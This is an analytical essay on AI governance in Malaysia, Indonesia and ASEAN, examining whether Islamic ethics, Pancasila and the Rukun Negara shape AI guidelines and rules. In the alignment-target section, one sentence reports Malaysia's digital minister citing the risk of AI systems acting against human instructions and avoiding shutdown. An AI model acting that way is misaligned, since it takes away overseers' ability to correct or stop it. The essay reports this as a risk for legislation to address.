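# Islamic Ethics and Southeast Asian Cultural Concepts in Regional AI Governance

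## AI guidelines, religion and the state in Malaysia, Indonesia and ASEAN

On 20 September 2024 the Malaysian government launched its National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics (AIGE), which cover how people should build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof said at the launch that the guidelines were in line with the Rukun Negara, Malaysia's national creed of 1970, whose first principle is belief in God. According to Bernama's *AIGE Proves Govt's Commitment To Create Safe, Ethical Technology Ecosystem* (2024), the rest of his speech dealt with transparency, bias, privacy and jobs. A release that day from the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MOSTI, 2024) listed five objectives and three groups of readers, and quoted Fadillah on safety, privacy, freedom and human rights, but did not mention the creed.

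Indonesian officials speak similarly about Pancasila, the five founding principles of their state: belief in one God, humanity, national unity, deliberative democracy and social justice. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) advises developers to respect cultural difference. Islamic scholars have separately asked whether a machine can bear responsibility and what honesty would require of it. Each of these efforts raises the question of whether it changes what regulators expect AI systems to do.

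A launch speech is weak evidence of whether a creed shaped an AI guideline. An official may invoke a creed that the guideline never mentions, and even a guideline that uses the creed's vocabulary may require nothing that a secular one would not. Even careful proposals from scholars bind nobody until an official adopts them. The weight of each claim therefore depends on whether it comes from a speech, a document or a scholar.

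### Soft law, binding rules and alignment targets

An AI guideline sets out how a government or international body wants people to design, sell and use AI. Most open with a short list of principles, such as fairness and accountability, then give advice for particular readers. Malaysia's Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MOSTI) wrote the National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics (AIGE) for the general public, policymakers and technology providers. The ministry described the AIGE as a living document and invited each sector to write its own, more specific guidance.

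Guidelines like the AIGE are soft law, meaning official guidance that carries no legal penalty. At the launch, Malaysia's science minister, Chang Lih Kang, called the AIGE a reference for industry rather than a legal requirement, and said he hoped that parts of it would eventually become law (The Star, *AIGE to serve as initial reference for industries, AI players*, 2024). Companies must still obey the Personal Data Protection Act and every other statute that already applies to them. Indonesia's deputy communications minister, Nezar Patria, similarly said that his ministry's December 2023 ethics guidelines lacked legal enforceability and that the country was working under "soft regulation", according to UGM, a public university in Yogyakarta.

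Indonesia's trade minister brought a binding regulation into force on 8 June 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires businesses that use AI in online commerce to tell consumers when AI has generated, displayed, recommended or promoted a product. Platform operators must also give people a way to complain about AI-generated information or have it corrected.

Some Indonesian measures fall between binding rules and voluntary guidance. A 2025 regulation from the communications ministry requires AI programming firms to adopt internal policies on data and AI ethics, but it doesn't set rules for what a system may say or do. Indonesia's Financial Services Authority issued AI guidance for banks in April 2025. Morrison Foerster classifies this guidance as a recommendation, but the authority calls it a minimum benchmark, so a bank would take a risk by ignoring it.

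Officials in both countries have defended the preference for soft law. Chang thought in 2024 that existing statutes were adequate. Hammam Riza heads KORIKA, which helped draft Indonesia's planned AI regulation. In VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations*, he argued against rushing into "hard law" and new sanctions, because they might burden innovation and because the government could make fuller use of existing rules. These arguments are neither religious nor particularly Southeast Asian, and ministers in many countries have made them.

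An alignment target is the behaviour or values that developers should make an AI system follow. Statutes mostly describe what people and companies must do, not how the system should behave. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, came close to stating an alignment target in parliament on 28 October 2026, while defending the AI Governance Bill that his ministry was drafting. Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* reports him saying that the government knew of the risk of AI systems acting against human instructions and avoiding shutdown, which the American developer Anthropic had reported. Following instructions and accepting shutdown is an alignment target, but the Indonesian duty to label AI-recommended goods is not, because a shop can meet it by changing its web page without changing the model.

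A national or religious value might change how AI systems are meant to behave, for example if a regulator wanted chatbots to refer questions about ritual to a qualified scholar. It might only add to companies' obligations, such as by requiring an extra review before release. Or it might do neither, and serve as a reason officials give for rules they would have written anyway.

### Islam in Malaysia's constitution

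Article 3 of Malaysia's Federal Constitution makes Islam the religion of the Federation and lets people practise other religions in peace and harmony. The Sun reported that in June 2025 the religious affairs minister, Mohd Na'im Mokhtar, cited Article 3 as the government's basis for defending Islamic institutions. The courts, however, have read the article narrowly. In 1988 the country's highest court refused to treat Islamic law as a standard that ordinary statutes must meet.

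In Malaysia, the states make most Islamic law. Item 1 of the State List, in the Ninth Schedule to the constitution, gives the thirteen states authority over Islamic law for "persons professing the religion of Islam". This covers marriage, inheritance, religious endowments and offences against the precepts of the faith. The federal parliament makes Islamic law only for the three Federal Territories, which include Kuala Lumpur. Trade and communications are federal matters. This division directly affects AI governance because parliament, which can regulate technology companies, does not make most Islamic law, and the state authorities that issue Islamic rulings have no general power over the technology trade.

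Those rulings can be legally binding. A fatwa is a qualified scholar's or body's opinion on a question of Islamic law, and in many countries it is only advisory. In Malaysia, each state has a fatwa committee under its mufti, the official who advises on Islamic law, and a fatwa becomes binding when the authorities publish it in the Gazette, the government's official journal. In Terengganu, the committee adopts the text, the Sultan assents, and the committee informs the state government. Once published, the fatwa binds every Muslim in the state. The *Administration of Islamic Law (Federal Territories) Act 1993* has a similar effect on Muslims living in the Federal Territories. It does not apply to non-Muslims, as Mohd Na'im stressed in Bernama's *Fatwas Under Federal Territories Mufti Bill Only Binding On Muslims* when he defended a new bill on the mufti's office. Rulings on AI may also differ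 between states, since committees can disagree and Perlis, unlike most states, draws on any of the accepted schools of Islamic law.

At the federal level, the Department of Islamic Development (JAKIM), part of the Prime Minister's Department, coordinates Islamic administration, certifies halal products and supports a national fatwa committee. Neither JAKIM nor the committee can make a fatwa binding on Muslims; a state must gazette it first.

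A recent judgment further limits fatwas, and it matters for AI developers because it concerns companies. In 2014 Selangor gazetted a fatwa declaring that SIS Forum, a Muslim women's rights group organised as a company, had deviated from Islamic teaching. The group challenged the fatwa in court, and on 19 June 2025 the Federal Court ruled in its favour by three to one in *SIS Forum (M) & Anor v Jawatankuasa Fatwa Negeri Selangor & Ors* (2025). The Chief Justice, Tengku Maimun Tuan Mat, reasoned that only natural persons can recite the profession of faith, pray, fast or make the pilgrimage. She added that a company "lacks the capacity to repent", as quoted in The Star's *Federal Court allows appeal by SIS over deviant fatwa ruling* (2025). A company therefore cannot profess Islam, so the states' power over persons who profess Islam does not extend to companies. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Malaysian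 Federal Court Held that a Fatwa Cannot Declare a Company 'Deviant'* explains that the fatwa stayed valid for individuals.

Companies build nearly all the AI systems that Malaysians use. Under the court's reasoning, a gazetted fatwa could forbid Muslims in Selangor to use a chatbot for religious advice, but it could not require the company that built the chatbot to retrain it. Only the federal parliament or a federal regulator could require that.

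Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim asked Islamic scholars for guidance on new technology on 1 December 2026, when he opened a session of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Putrajaya. The academy, the body of jurists attached to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, held the session together with JAKIM. Astro Awani's *Penerapan AI perlu berlandas aspek kemanusiaan, nilai dan etika* reports that Anwar said the use of new technology must always rest on religion and morals, and that political leaders alone should not decide such questions. He also said that Malaysia hoped to draw on the academy's fatwas, though these have no legal force in Malaysia unless a domestic authority adopts them.

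### Belief in one God in Indonesia

Indonesia has more Muslims than almost any other country, yet its constitution does not name Islam. In August 1945 its drafters removed a clause that would have obliged Muslims to follow Islamic law and settled on belief in one God, the first principle of Pancasila. Article 29 of the constitution bases the state on that belief and guarantees freedom of worship. In practice the government recognises six religions (Islam, Protestantism, Catholicism, Hinduism, Buddhism and Confucianism). A 2017 Constitutional Court ruling also requires it to let followers of indigenous beliefs record those beliefs on identity documents. The central government is responsible for religious affairs except in Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra, which has its own Islamic criminal code under a special autonomy law.

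Three organisations hold most of the Islamic authority in Indonesia. The Indonesian Council of Ulama (MUI), founded in 1975 with government backing, brings together scholars from many groups and issues fatwas. Nahdlatul Ulama and Muhammadiyah are mass movements, each with tens of millions of followers and its own forum for ruling on new questions. All three strongly influence what Muslims do, but their rulings are not a form of law. Indonesia's statute on lawmaking does not include fatwas in its list of types of legislation.

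A fatwa gains legal force in Indonesia when a statute brings it in. The 2008 Islamic banking law, the standard example, requires Islamic banks to follow sharia principles as set out in the fatwas of the Indonesian Ulema Council (MUI), and has the financial regulator write those fatwas into its own rules. Halal certification gives MUI's scholars a comparable role. No such statute covers AI. In July 2026, under the slogan "digital jihad", MUI warned against learning religion from AI without a teacher, stressing the chain of transmission from teacher to pupil and scholars' role in it. The warning, which Kompas.com's *MUI Canangkan Jihad Digital* (2026) describes, was advice to believers and created no duty for developers.

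### How ASEAN decides

ASEAN has eleven member states and no parliament. Its Charter, in force since 2008, bases decisions on consultation and consensus, so in practice a proposal passes when no member objects strongly enough to block it. If consensus fails, the heads of government may decide at the ASEAN Summit how to settle the matter. Members can sign treaties, which bind the states that ratify them, but no ASEAN body can make law for companies or citizens inside a member state. Grace Yuehan Wang of the London School of Economics notes in *ASEAN's Approach to AI Governance* that the association's 2024 AI guide is voluntary and leaves the specifics to companies and local regulators. The need for consensus probably also shapes the guide's wording. The members include Muslim-majority Brunei, Buddhist-majority Thailand, the mostly Catholic Philippines and communist-ruled Vietnam, and they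 can all accept the phrase "cultural differences" but might not all accept a named religious value.

### The OECD and UNESCO baseline

Two soft-law texts serve as the baseline for judging whether a regional document adds anything to what governments had already agreed elsewhere.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. There are five, and they apply to everyone who develops or runs AI:

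- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Neither Malaysia nor Indonesia was a member, but Indonesia endorsed a G20 text drawn from the principles in the same year.

UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021 with the support of all its member states, including Malaysia and Indonesia. It sets out ten principles based on four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Most of the principles overlap with the OECD's, but UNESCO adds others, such as proportionality (using AI no further than a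 legitimate aim requires), human oversight, and public awareness and literacy. Under the Recommendation, it must always be possible to trace responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity, and states should not give AI systems legal personality. The Recommendation also includes respect for cultural diversity, so a regional guide that does the same is still consistent with this international baseline.

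Both governments acknowledge drawing on international AI frameworks. Sharef writes in *Advancing with AI at the fore* that Malaysia's seven AI principles align with those of UNESCO, the OECD and the European Commission, and the consultancy Deloitte describes the AIGE's principles as adapted from the UNESCO and OECD standards. According to The Jakarta Post's *Governing AI preserving democracy* (2025), Nezar announced that Indonesia's regulation would draw on the UNESCO and OECD standards and the European Union's AI Act. In March 2023, the philosophy faculty at Universitas Gadjah Mada held a webinar with UNESCO on placing the UNESCO Recommendation within Pancasila, Indonesia's national creed (rahmatalfianto, *The Faculty of Philosophy at UGM (Universitas Gadjah Mada) and UNESCO Launch*, 2023).

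The baseline sets a fairly strict test for Islamic influence. In June 2026 Gobind told parliament that the AI Governance Bill would hold people or organisations answerable for harm from AI (Astro Awani's *Manusia, organisasi bertanggungjawab urus risiko sistem AI* (2026)). An Islamic jurist might well reach the same rule from Islamic premises, but UNESCO's members had already agreed on it in 2021, so the rule alone is no evidence of Islamic influence. A principle can rest on more than one foundation, and a Muslim official who calls fairness a religious duty is not pretending, but a company has to do the same thing either way.

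### The main instruments, 2020 to December 2026

Neither Malaysia nor Indonesia had a general AI statute in early December 2026, but Malaysia was closer to one. Gobind expected to table the AI Governance Bill early in 2027, with stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight for high-risk systems, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). On 24 November he added an AI incident reporting mechanism to the proposals (Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026)).

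Indonesia's main text is a draft presidential regulation on AI ethics dated 27 January 2026 (the Draft AI Ethics Regulation). Mondaq describes it as covering data providers and the developers, providers and operators of AI systems, among others. By June the communications ministry had sent it to the State Secretariat with a draft AI roadmap for 2026 to 2029, according to *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (Juwita, 2026). On 19 October the minister, Meutya Hafid, was still describing a regulation and a roadmap as in preparation (Antara News' *Indonesia must determine its own AI development pace* (2026)). At the end of that month Nezar said that the country was relying on its electronic transactions and personal data laws in the meantime (Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026)).

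| Date | Issuer | Instrument | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2020 | Indonesia | National AI strategy, 2020–2045 | None; policy plan |
| November 2021 | UNESCO | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Soft law |
| August 2022 | Malaysia | National AI roadmap, 2021–2025 | None; policy plan |
| December 2023 | Indonesia, communications ministry | Circular 9 of 2023 on AI ethics | Soft law |
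| December 2023 | Indonesia, Financial Services Authority and four industry associations | AI ethics guide for financial technology | Soft law |
| February 2024 | ASEAN | Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | Soft law |
| September 2024 | Malaysia | AIGE | Soft law |
| January 2025 | ASEAN | Expanded guide on generative AI | Soft law |
| April 2025 | Indonesia, Financial Services Authority | AI governance guidance for banks | Soft law, though the authority calls it a minimum benchmark |
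| October 2025 | Indonesia, communications ministry | Regulation 15 of 2025 on AI programming businesses | Binding |
| January 2026 | Indonesia | Draft AI Ethics Regulation | None yet; still in preparation in October 2026 |
| June 2026 | Indonesia, trade ministry | Regulation 19 of 2026 on electronic commerce | Binding |
| June 2026 | Indonesia | Draft presidential regulation on the AI roadmap, 2026–2029 | None yet; still in preparation in October 2026 |
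| Drafting during 2026 | Malaysia, Digital Ministry | AI Governance Bill | None yet; minister expects to table it in early 2027 |

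## Pancasila in Indonesia's AI ethics rules

Pancasila is more prominent in Indonesia's first national AI plan than in either of the ethics texts that followed. BPPT, then the government's agency for applied technology, published the plan in 2020. One of the plan's four missions is ethical AI in keeping with Pancasila. In December 2023 the communications ministry issued a circular listing nine ethical values for AI, and Pancasila is not among them. The Draft AI Ethics Regulation of January 2026 refers to Pancasila again, but in the preamble.

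### The 2020 strategy

The mission in BPPT's *Strategi Nasional Kecerdasan Artifisial 2020-2045* (2020) commits the government to orient AI policy towards all five principles of Pancasila and to allow no research or application that conflicts with them. A later chapter lists the values that, in BPPT's view, put Pancasila into practice.

The most detailed entry on that list, benefit to humanity, is also the most practical part of the strategy. It sets six conditions for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness and security, data governance and privacy, transparency, social and environmental well-being, and diversity with non-discrimination and fairness. All six match requirements that an expert group of the European Commission had published a year earlier, in April 2019, under almost the same names. Both documents also describe the same three forms of human oversight: a person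 can step into every decision, intervene during design and monitor the system as it runs, or oversee its whole activity and decide whether and when to use it. The European group's seventh requirement, accountability, appears later in BPPT's list.

The entry that names Pancasila is much vaguer. AI development must rest on Pancasila as the foundation of the state, which BPPT explains as a family-like outlook that puts the mass of the people first while respecting each individual's dignity. A regulator who applied this outlook might let hospitals pool patient records for the public good with less individual consent than European law requires. BPPT drew no such conclusion, and it asked developers to guarantee privacy.

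Belief in God also appears in the strategy, where faith and piety is the first of ten principles that BPPT took from a 2019 law on science and technology. The others include humanity, justice, scientific truth, respect for traditional knowledge and local wisdom, state sovereignty, and *kemaslahatan* (public benefit), an everyday Indonesian word built on the Arabic *maslahah*. BPPT did not explain how the principle of faith should change what developers do.

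Some of the strategy's firmer positions rest on grounds other than Pancasila. BPPT held that AI cannot be a legal subject with rights and duties because it is a product of human technology. It also planned a multidisciplinary ethics commission under the 2019 law, with the power to grant ethical clearance, supervise codes of research ethics and punish breaches. The commission could at least have decided case by case what Pancasila rules out.

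### What each principle might require

When Gadjah Mada's philosophy faculty launched its recommendation with UNESCO in March 2023, the dean, Siti Murtiningsih, said that people still saw Pancasila's five values as abstract and universal, and that they needed translating into something concrete, such as rules. Fakultas Filsafat UGM, the faculty's news page, reports that she suggested starting with transparency, capability, sustainability, resilience, credibility and democracy, but it does not link any of these to a particular principle. UNESCO's Undral Ganbaatar described a strategy for ethical AI that begins with a national research project to combine Pancasila values with UNESCO's recommendations, according to rahmatalfianto. At a related training course for 50 lecturers, the faculty's vice dean still spoke of searching for values suited to Indonesia, UGM reported.

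Yuwono, Sebastian and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic attempt in *Ethics of Using Artificial Intelligence Reviewed from Pancasila and Bhinneka Tunggal Ika*, which goes through Pancasila's five principles in order. The paper appeared in the journal of BPIP, the state agency that promotes Pancasila. In it, they complain that earlier writing on Pancasila and technology mostly declares principles.

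Yuwono and colleagues derive what they call transcendental responsibility from belief in one God. They say developers should remember that humans are created beings with limits, and should not use AI to degrade human morality. They conclude that Indonesia should reject any artificial general intelligence that stands above humans, and that developers must cut the carbon footprint of data centres and model training. Their argument leaves out several steps between belief in God and cutting emissions, and an atheist could also support the cuts.

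In this reading, the principle of humanity requires respect for dignity and protection from exploitation and the loss of skills. In practice, this means strictly assessing an algorithm's impact and giving people a way to complain when it has wronged them. The principle of national unity, in the same reading, supports digital sovereignty. It means that Indonesia should build its own AI industry, treat national data as a strategic asset and protect public debate from AI-made disinformation, because dependence on foreign platforms could become a new form of colonialism.

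They think deliberative democracy requires citizens to meet and discuss particular AI issues, not just click a consent button. It also requires elected bodies to oversee the government's own use of AI. They treat social justice as a matter of distribution, which calls for equal access to infrastructure and digital literacy, social security for workers whom AI affects, and public funds to help small businesses develop AI.

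Most of this is policy for governments and companies. The proposals closest to an alignment target derive from the national motto, *Bhinneka Tunggal Ika* (roughly, "different but still one"). Yuwono and colleagues treat the motto as a test for all five principles. They want training data that reflects Indonesia's ethnic groups, regions and languages, models that work in regional languages, and systems configured to encourage dialogue and hinder hate speech. A developer would have to change the model to comply. The study is purely conceptual, and the framework was not tested on a working system. The journal accepted it in late April 2026, three months after the date on the Draft AI Ethics Regulation.

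### Circular 9 of 2023

The communications ministry addressed Circular 9 to AI programming businesses and to public and private operators of electronic systems. InfoKomputer, an Indonesian technology magazine, reprinted the circular's nine values and the duties that follow them.

| Value in the circular | What it asks | Nearest OECD or UNESCO principle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusivity | Heed equality, justice and peace when producing information and innovations | Diversity and inclusiveness; just and peaceful societies |
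| Humanity | Protect human rights, social relations, beliefs and opinions | Human rights and dignity |
| Security | Keep users and their data safe, so that nobody suffers harm | Security and safety |
| Accessibility | Give every user equal access, without discrimination | Fairness |
| Transparency | Be open about the data used, to prevent misuse | Transparency |
| Credibility and accountability | Make sure that information from AI is trustworthy and that someone answers for it when it reaches the public | Accountability |
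| Personal data protection | Comply with data protection law | Privacy |
| Sustainable development and environment | Weigh the effects on people, the environment and other living things | Sustainability |
| Intellectual property | Comply with intellectual property law | No principle of its own |

The nine values and the duties do not contain the words Pancasila, God or religion. The nearest phrase is under humanity, where the ministry asks providers to protect *kepercayaan yang dianut*, the beliefs that people hold, which the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia (2024) translates as "belief system". Indonesia's constitution uses *kepercayaan* alongside *agama*, the ordinary word for religion, but the ministry used only *kepercayaan*, the broader term. This wording protects believers much as a human rights text would, and sets no requirement for the AI system concerning God. A reference to Pancasila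 in the circular's opening recitals would not add to these duties.

The ministry listed no value for belief in God, national unity or deliberation, which are three of the five Pancasila principles. The other two are humanity and justice, but those words are common in ethics codes. The only listed value without a close OECD or UNESCO counterpart is intellectual property, which is unrelated to Pancasila.

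Most of the duties are general: educating the public, preventing racism, managing risks and crises, and informing users about possible harm. A more specific duty requires providers to ensure that AI does not set policy or make decisions in matters that concern humanity. Read strictly, this would keep an AI system from deciding on its own who receives medical care, but the ministry did not define which matters count. UNESCO's members had already agreed that life-and-death decisions should stay with people.

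The minister at the time, Budi Arie Setiadi, called the circular a bridge to a binding law. In *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*, Nandini explained on behalf of the ministry's legal bureau that the circular is outside the official hierarchy of legislation. ANTARA reported that a company that ignores it may still face a penalty if it breaks another law in the process.

### The Draft AI Ethics Regulation

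Lawyers at two Jakarta firms have summarised the draft presidential regulation. Fitrianggraeni and Putri, who cite a 2025 version, write that Pancasila appears in the "Considering" section, which gives the reasons for the regulation. They call Pancasila the regulation's primary moral foundation and connect it with human rights, social justice and human dignity.

The preamble's reference to Pancasila is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Indonesia's 2011 statute on lawmaking makes Pancasila the source of all state law. The same reference would fit a regulation on any subject, such as fisheries. Only the articles create duties, and *Indonesian Ethics On Artificial Intelligence* (Audria Putri, 2026) describes them as they appear in the version of 27 January 2026.

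Articles 6 and 7 sort AI into three levels of risk. Unacceptable uses threaten users' safety and human rights. The appendix gives two examples: live face recognition in public places without a legal basis, and social scoring that combines sensitive personal data to decide who can use a service. High-risk systems either process sensitive data (such as health, biometric, financial or children's data) or could significantly affect people in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to finance. Low-risk systems pose little or no threat to human rights or public safety. Examples include a chatbot that gives an office's opening hours and, usually, a shop's recommendation system.

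Article 9 requires ministries, institutions and businesses to monitor how they carry out AI ethics, and offers four ways of doing so:

- self-assessment, covering matters such as bias, privacy and accountability for decisions
- incident reports, which a ministry receives and may forward to the company concerned
- regular reports by ministries on their own sectors
- an integrated monitoring system, for which the draft gives no technical details yet

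Fitrianggraeni and Putri describe the self-assessment as mandatory, with periodic questionnaires for the authorities, whereas Putri describes it as one of several permitted mechanisms. The two firms may have read different versions.

Article 10 exempts sensitive defence and security uses from this monitoring, along with non-commercial testing and research, as long as they comply with existing law. Article 11 would give ministries and businesses two years after the regulation takes effect to prepare. Article 13 lets the communications ministry set up a National AI Ethics Forum to help coordinate the work. Although the draft would become a presidential regulation, it has no full licensing or sanctions regime, so in practice it would be close to soft law.

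The Pancasila principle of social justice could support stricter treatment of systems that decide who gets a loan or a school place, and the principle of deliberation could support the forum, but both duties have closer sources. The categories of sensitive data broadly follow Indonesia's 2022 data protection law, the European Union's AI Act has a similar list of high-risk fields, and UNESCO's Recommendation already calls for governance that involves many groups and rejects social scoring. The appendix objects to social scoring partly because it may undermine individual autonomy. That reason is odd in a text derived from Pancasila as BPPT had explained it, since BPPT had contrasted the creed with an individualistic outlook.

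The ministry did not mention Pancasila when it explained the background to the regulation. In written answers to a university student, Nandini cited safety, security, the many kinds of risk that AI poses and the lack of a national ethics guide. The ministry has also begun drafting more detailed rules to implement the regulation. *Usulan Perubahan dan atau Penambahan Kelompok Masyarakat Sipil untuk Pelaporan Insiden KA* (Ramzy M., 2026) quotes the draft's definition of AI ethics as moral principles that make the development and use of AI responsible, fair, transparent, respectful of privacy, secure, open to human oversight and lawful. The definition does not mention Pancasila, though it would have been an obvious place to do so if the drafters had wanted the creed to guide how companies apply the rules.

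Fitrianggraeni and Putri make one stronger claim, that ministries should integrate social justice and national unity into AI algorithms. That would be an alignment target drawn from Pancasila, but they cite a philosophy paper for this claim rather than the draft.

Khasri (2024), of Gadjah Mada's philosophy faculty, completed *Etika Kecerdasan Artifisial (AI)* in January 2025. Khasri asks what could justify AI rules, a question in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and rest on. Khasri mainly argues that AI cannot be a moral agent because it lacks consciousness. Whatever an AI system does is subordinate to human action, so it always carries human values, and people remain responsible for it. Khasri also argues that regulators should leave room to re-evaluate their rules, since moral views change with society.

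The step from consciousness to moral agency is open to dispute, because some philosophers think the right kind of reasoning and control would be enough without consciousness. The practical conclusion does not depend on that step, since BPPT had already denied AI legal standing without discussing consciousness. Khasri's point about liability is more pressing for the draft, which sorts systems by risk and leaves liability to other laws. Citing the legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila, Khasri argues that sorting systems by risk does not by itself secure the rights of people whom AI harms, so risk rules need liability law beside them.

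### Objections and delay

Industry has objected to the draft's practical provisions. On 13 February, BSA (2026), a trade association of software companies, raised concerns with the government about the definition of AI, risk categories, risk mitigation, monitoring and evaluation, and incident reporting, and asked for further consultation. BSA's summary of its concerns does not mention Pancasila, as one would expect if the creed places no burden on companies. In June, Juwita reported that American technology companies were putting pressure on the government as the rules neared completion.

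Civil society groups want stricter rules on complaints and incident reports. Under the ministry's draft implementing rules, users may complain to a director general at the ministry or directly to the company. Ramzy M., of the digital rights group SAFEnet, wrote with contributors from several other organisations that anyone affected by an AI system should be able to complain, even if they don't use it. They proposed that companies keep records for at least five years, settle complaints within 30 days (with one possible extension) and report serious incidents within three days. They also want a right to human review of important automated decisions. They cite human rights, existing Indonesian law, European legislation and South Korea's AI law in support. The ministry and the civil society groups disagree about how much the rules should demand, but neither bases its case on Pancasila.

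The regulation has moved slowly. In January, a research brief from Indonesia's parliament, DPR RI (2026), listed the ethics regulation and the roadmap as government priorities for the year. Both drafts had reached the State Secretariat, which prepares texts for the president's signature, but the government was still preparing the rules on 17 July, according to CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026). Ramzy M. still referred to the regulation as a draft in September, and by early December there had been no announcement that President Prabowo had signed it. Circular 9 remains the interim national framework until he signs the regulation.

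### The binding rule for online shops

The trade ministry acted faster. Morrison Foerster explains that, besides the labelling duty, the ministry's Regulation 19 of 2026 requires online businesses to ensure that AI-generated information is accurate and that someone is accountable for it. Platform operators must also maintain internal AI governance in proportion to the risk.

The accuracy duty requires more than labelling AI-generated content. If a shop's chatbot gives a false battery life for a product, telling customers that a chatbot wrote the description doesn't correct the error. The shop has to check the output, restrict what the chatbot can answer or find a better model. Because the business chooses among these, the regulation doesn't directly set an alignment target, but it does give the business a legal reason to want a system that states only what is true.

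The trade ministry's accuracy requirement resembles an earlier principle in Circular 9, that information from AI should be trustworthy and someone should be accountable for it. The ministry may not have had the circular in mind, but this is the clearest case of an Indonesian AI value becoming a binding duty. That value, credibility, does not depend on Pancasila. The draft ethics regulation would treat most shop recommendation systems as low-risk, but they already face an enforceable rule because the trade ministry regulated them to protect consumers.

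### Does Pancasila lead to distinct AI rules?

To show that it does, a defender would have to establish that Pancasila's five principles have definite content, that this content differs from the OECD and UNESCO baseline, and that drafters derive duties from the principles' content.

Indonesia's history makes it hard to establish exactly what Pancasila means. Sukarno, who proposed the principles in June 1945, said that they could be condensed into three, or even into one, *gotong royong* (mutual help). As president he upheld Pancasila while relying on the Communist Party for support. Suharto, who replaced him, banned the party but also invoked Pancasila. From 1985 his government made every social organisation adopt it as its sole ideological basis. The elected governments since 1998 have kept it too.

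Pancasila is just as open to interpretation when people apply it to AI. An official could cite national unity to make chatbots refuse political criticism that might divide the country, or to make them speak Javanese and Acehnese. Yuwono and colleagues think that belief in God rules out AI that stands above humans, but a believer might see building it as a proper use of God-given reason.

Tegar's *Pemerintah Dorong Penggunaan AI yang Etis Sesuai Nilai Pancasila* reports an interview on 1 October 2026 with Warsito, a deputy at the coordinating ministry for human development and culture. Warsito said that the substance of Pancasila had not changed and that people needed to adapt how they applied it. His example of applying the principle of humanity was to respect others and not spread harmful information, which is advice to users rather than a specification for AI systems.

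Warsito's distinction is reasonable in principle. Equality before the law is also elastic, and courts have given it definite content through many decisions. The same could happen for Pancasila in AI if an institution had the power to decide disputed cases. BPPT's proposed ethics commission might have decided such cases, but the forum in the draft regulation would only help to coordinate.

It's also hard to find anything in Pancasila that differs from the baseline. In remarks published by the UGM Faculty of Philosophy, Meyda Nento of UNESCO's Jakarta office said the values in UNESCO's Recommendation "strongly resonate" with Pancasila. She meant this as encouragement, but the closer the match, the less Pancasila adds. The likeliest differences are belief in God and BPPT's preference for the people as a whole over the individual. Neither has led to a duty in the strategy, the circular or the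 draft. Companies would face the same risk levels, self-assessments and deadlines if the president's office deleted Pancasila from the preamble.

Defenders can reply that Pancasila is meant to be broad. The 1945 compromise over Islamic law was intended to let Christians and Hindus accept the state as their own. A Muslim official and a Balinese Hindu can endorse the same AI rule by appealing to Pancasila, without agreeing on theology. This may well help a regulation win acceptance that a UNESCO text would not, although people who believe in no god have less reason to feel included. This argument explains why Indonesians might accept an AI rule, but a developer would still need another source to learn what the rule should require.

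## The Rukun Negara and Islamic institutions in Malaysia's AI policy

The Rukun Negara is more prominent in MOSTI's *The National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics* (the AIGE) than Pancasila is in Indonesia's circular or draft regulation. MOSTI matched every principle of the Malaysian creed to an AI principle and added a page on Islam. But the AIGE is voluntary. Ministers have announced binding duties for the AI Governance Bill, citing safety, accountability, the protection of children and national sovereignty.

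### The creed of 1970

Pancasila is slightly older than the Indonesian constitution, whereas the Rukun Negara came 13 years after Malaya's independence and followed a crisis. In May 1969 violence between Malays and Chinese in Kuala Lumpur killed 196 people by the official count, and the government suspended parliament. A National Consultative Council, with members from different communities, then worked on a statement of common values, which the King proclaimed on 31 August 1970. Its five principles are:

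- belief in God
- loyalty to the King and the country
- the supremacy of the constitution
- the rule of law
- courtesy and morality

The Rukun Negara and Pancasila both begin with belief in God but otherwise have little in common. Three of the Malaysian principles are about respecting existing institutions, and none of the five corresponds to Pancasila's social justice or deliberation. The 1970 declaration does open with broader aims, including a just society, a liberal approach to the country's varied cultural traditions, and a society oriented towards modern science and technology. These aims would have suited an AI guideline rather well, but MOSTI used only the five principles.

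The creeds also differ in legal status. Pancasila is in the preamble to Indonesia's constitution, and a statute makes it the source of all state law. Schoolchildren recite the Rukun Negara, but it is neither part of Malaysia's constitution nor a statute, so a court cannot strike down a law merely for conflicting with it. In 2017, campaigners proposed making it the constitution's preamble, which would have brought its status closer to Pancasila's. MOSTI calls the Rukun Negara a complementary text that clarifies the spirit of the constitution.

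### What the AIGE asks of its readers

The government introduced the AIGE's seven principles in its AI roadmap of August 2022, two years before the guidelines came out:

- **Fairness:** avoid bias against users, taking account of age, gender, religion and ethnicity.
- **Reliability, safety and control:** test systems thoroughly and keep them under ultimate human control.
- **Privacy and security:** get consent for personal data where necessary, and protect the data throughout the system's life.
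- **Inclusiveness:** make sure that AI benefits everyone, including vulnerable groups.
- **Transparency:** disclose when AI is helping to make a decision, and let people challenge the result.
- **Accountability:** developers and owners answer for whether a system works properly.
- **Pursuit of human benefit and happiness:** respect human-centred values and improve the quality of life.

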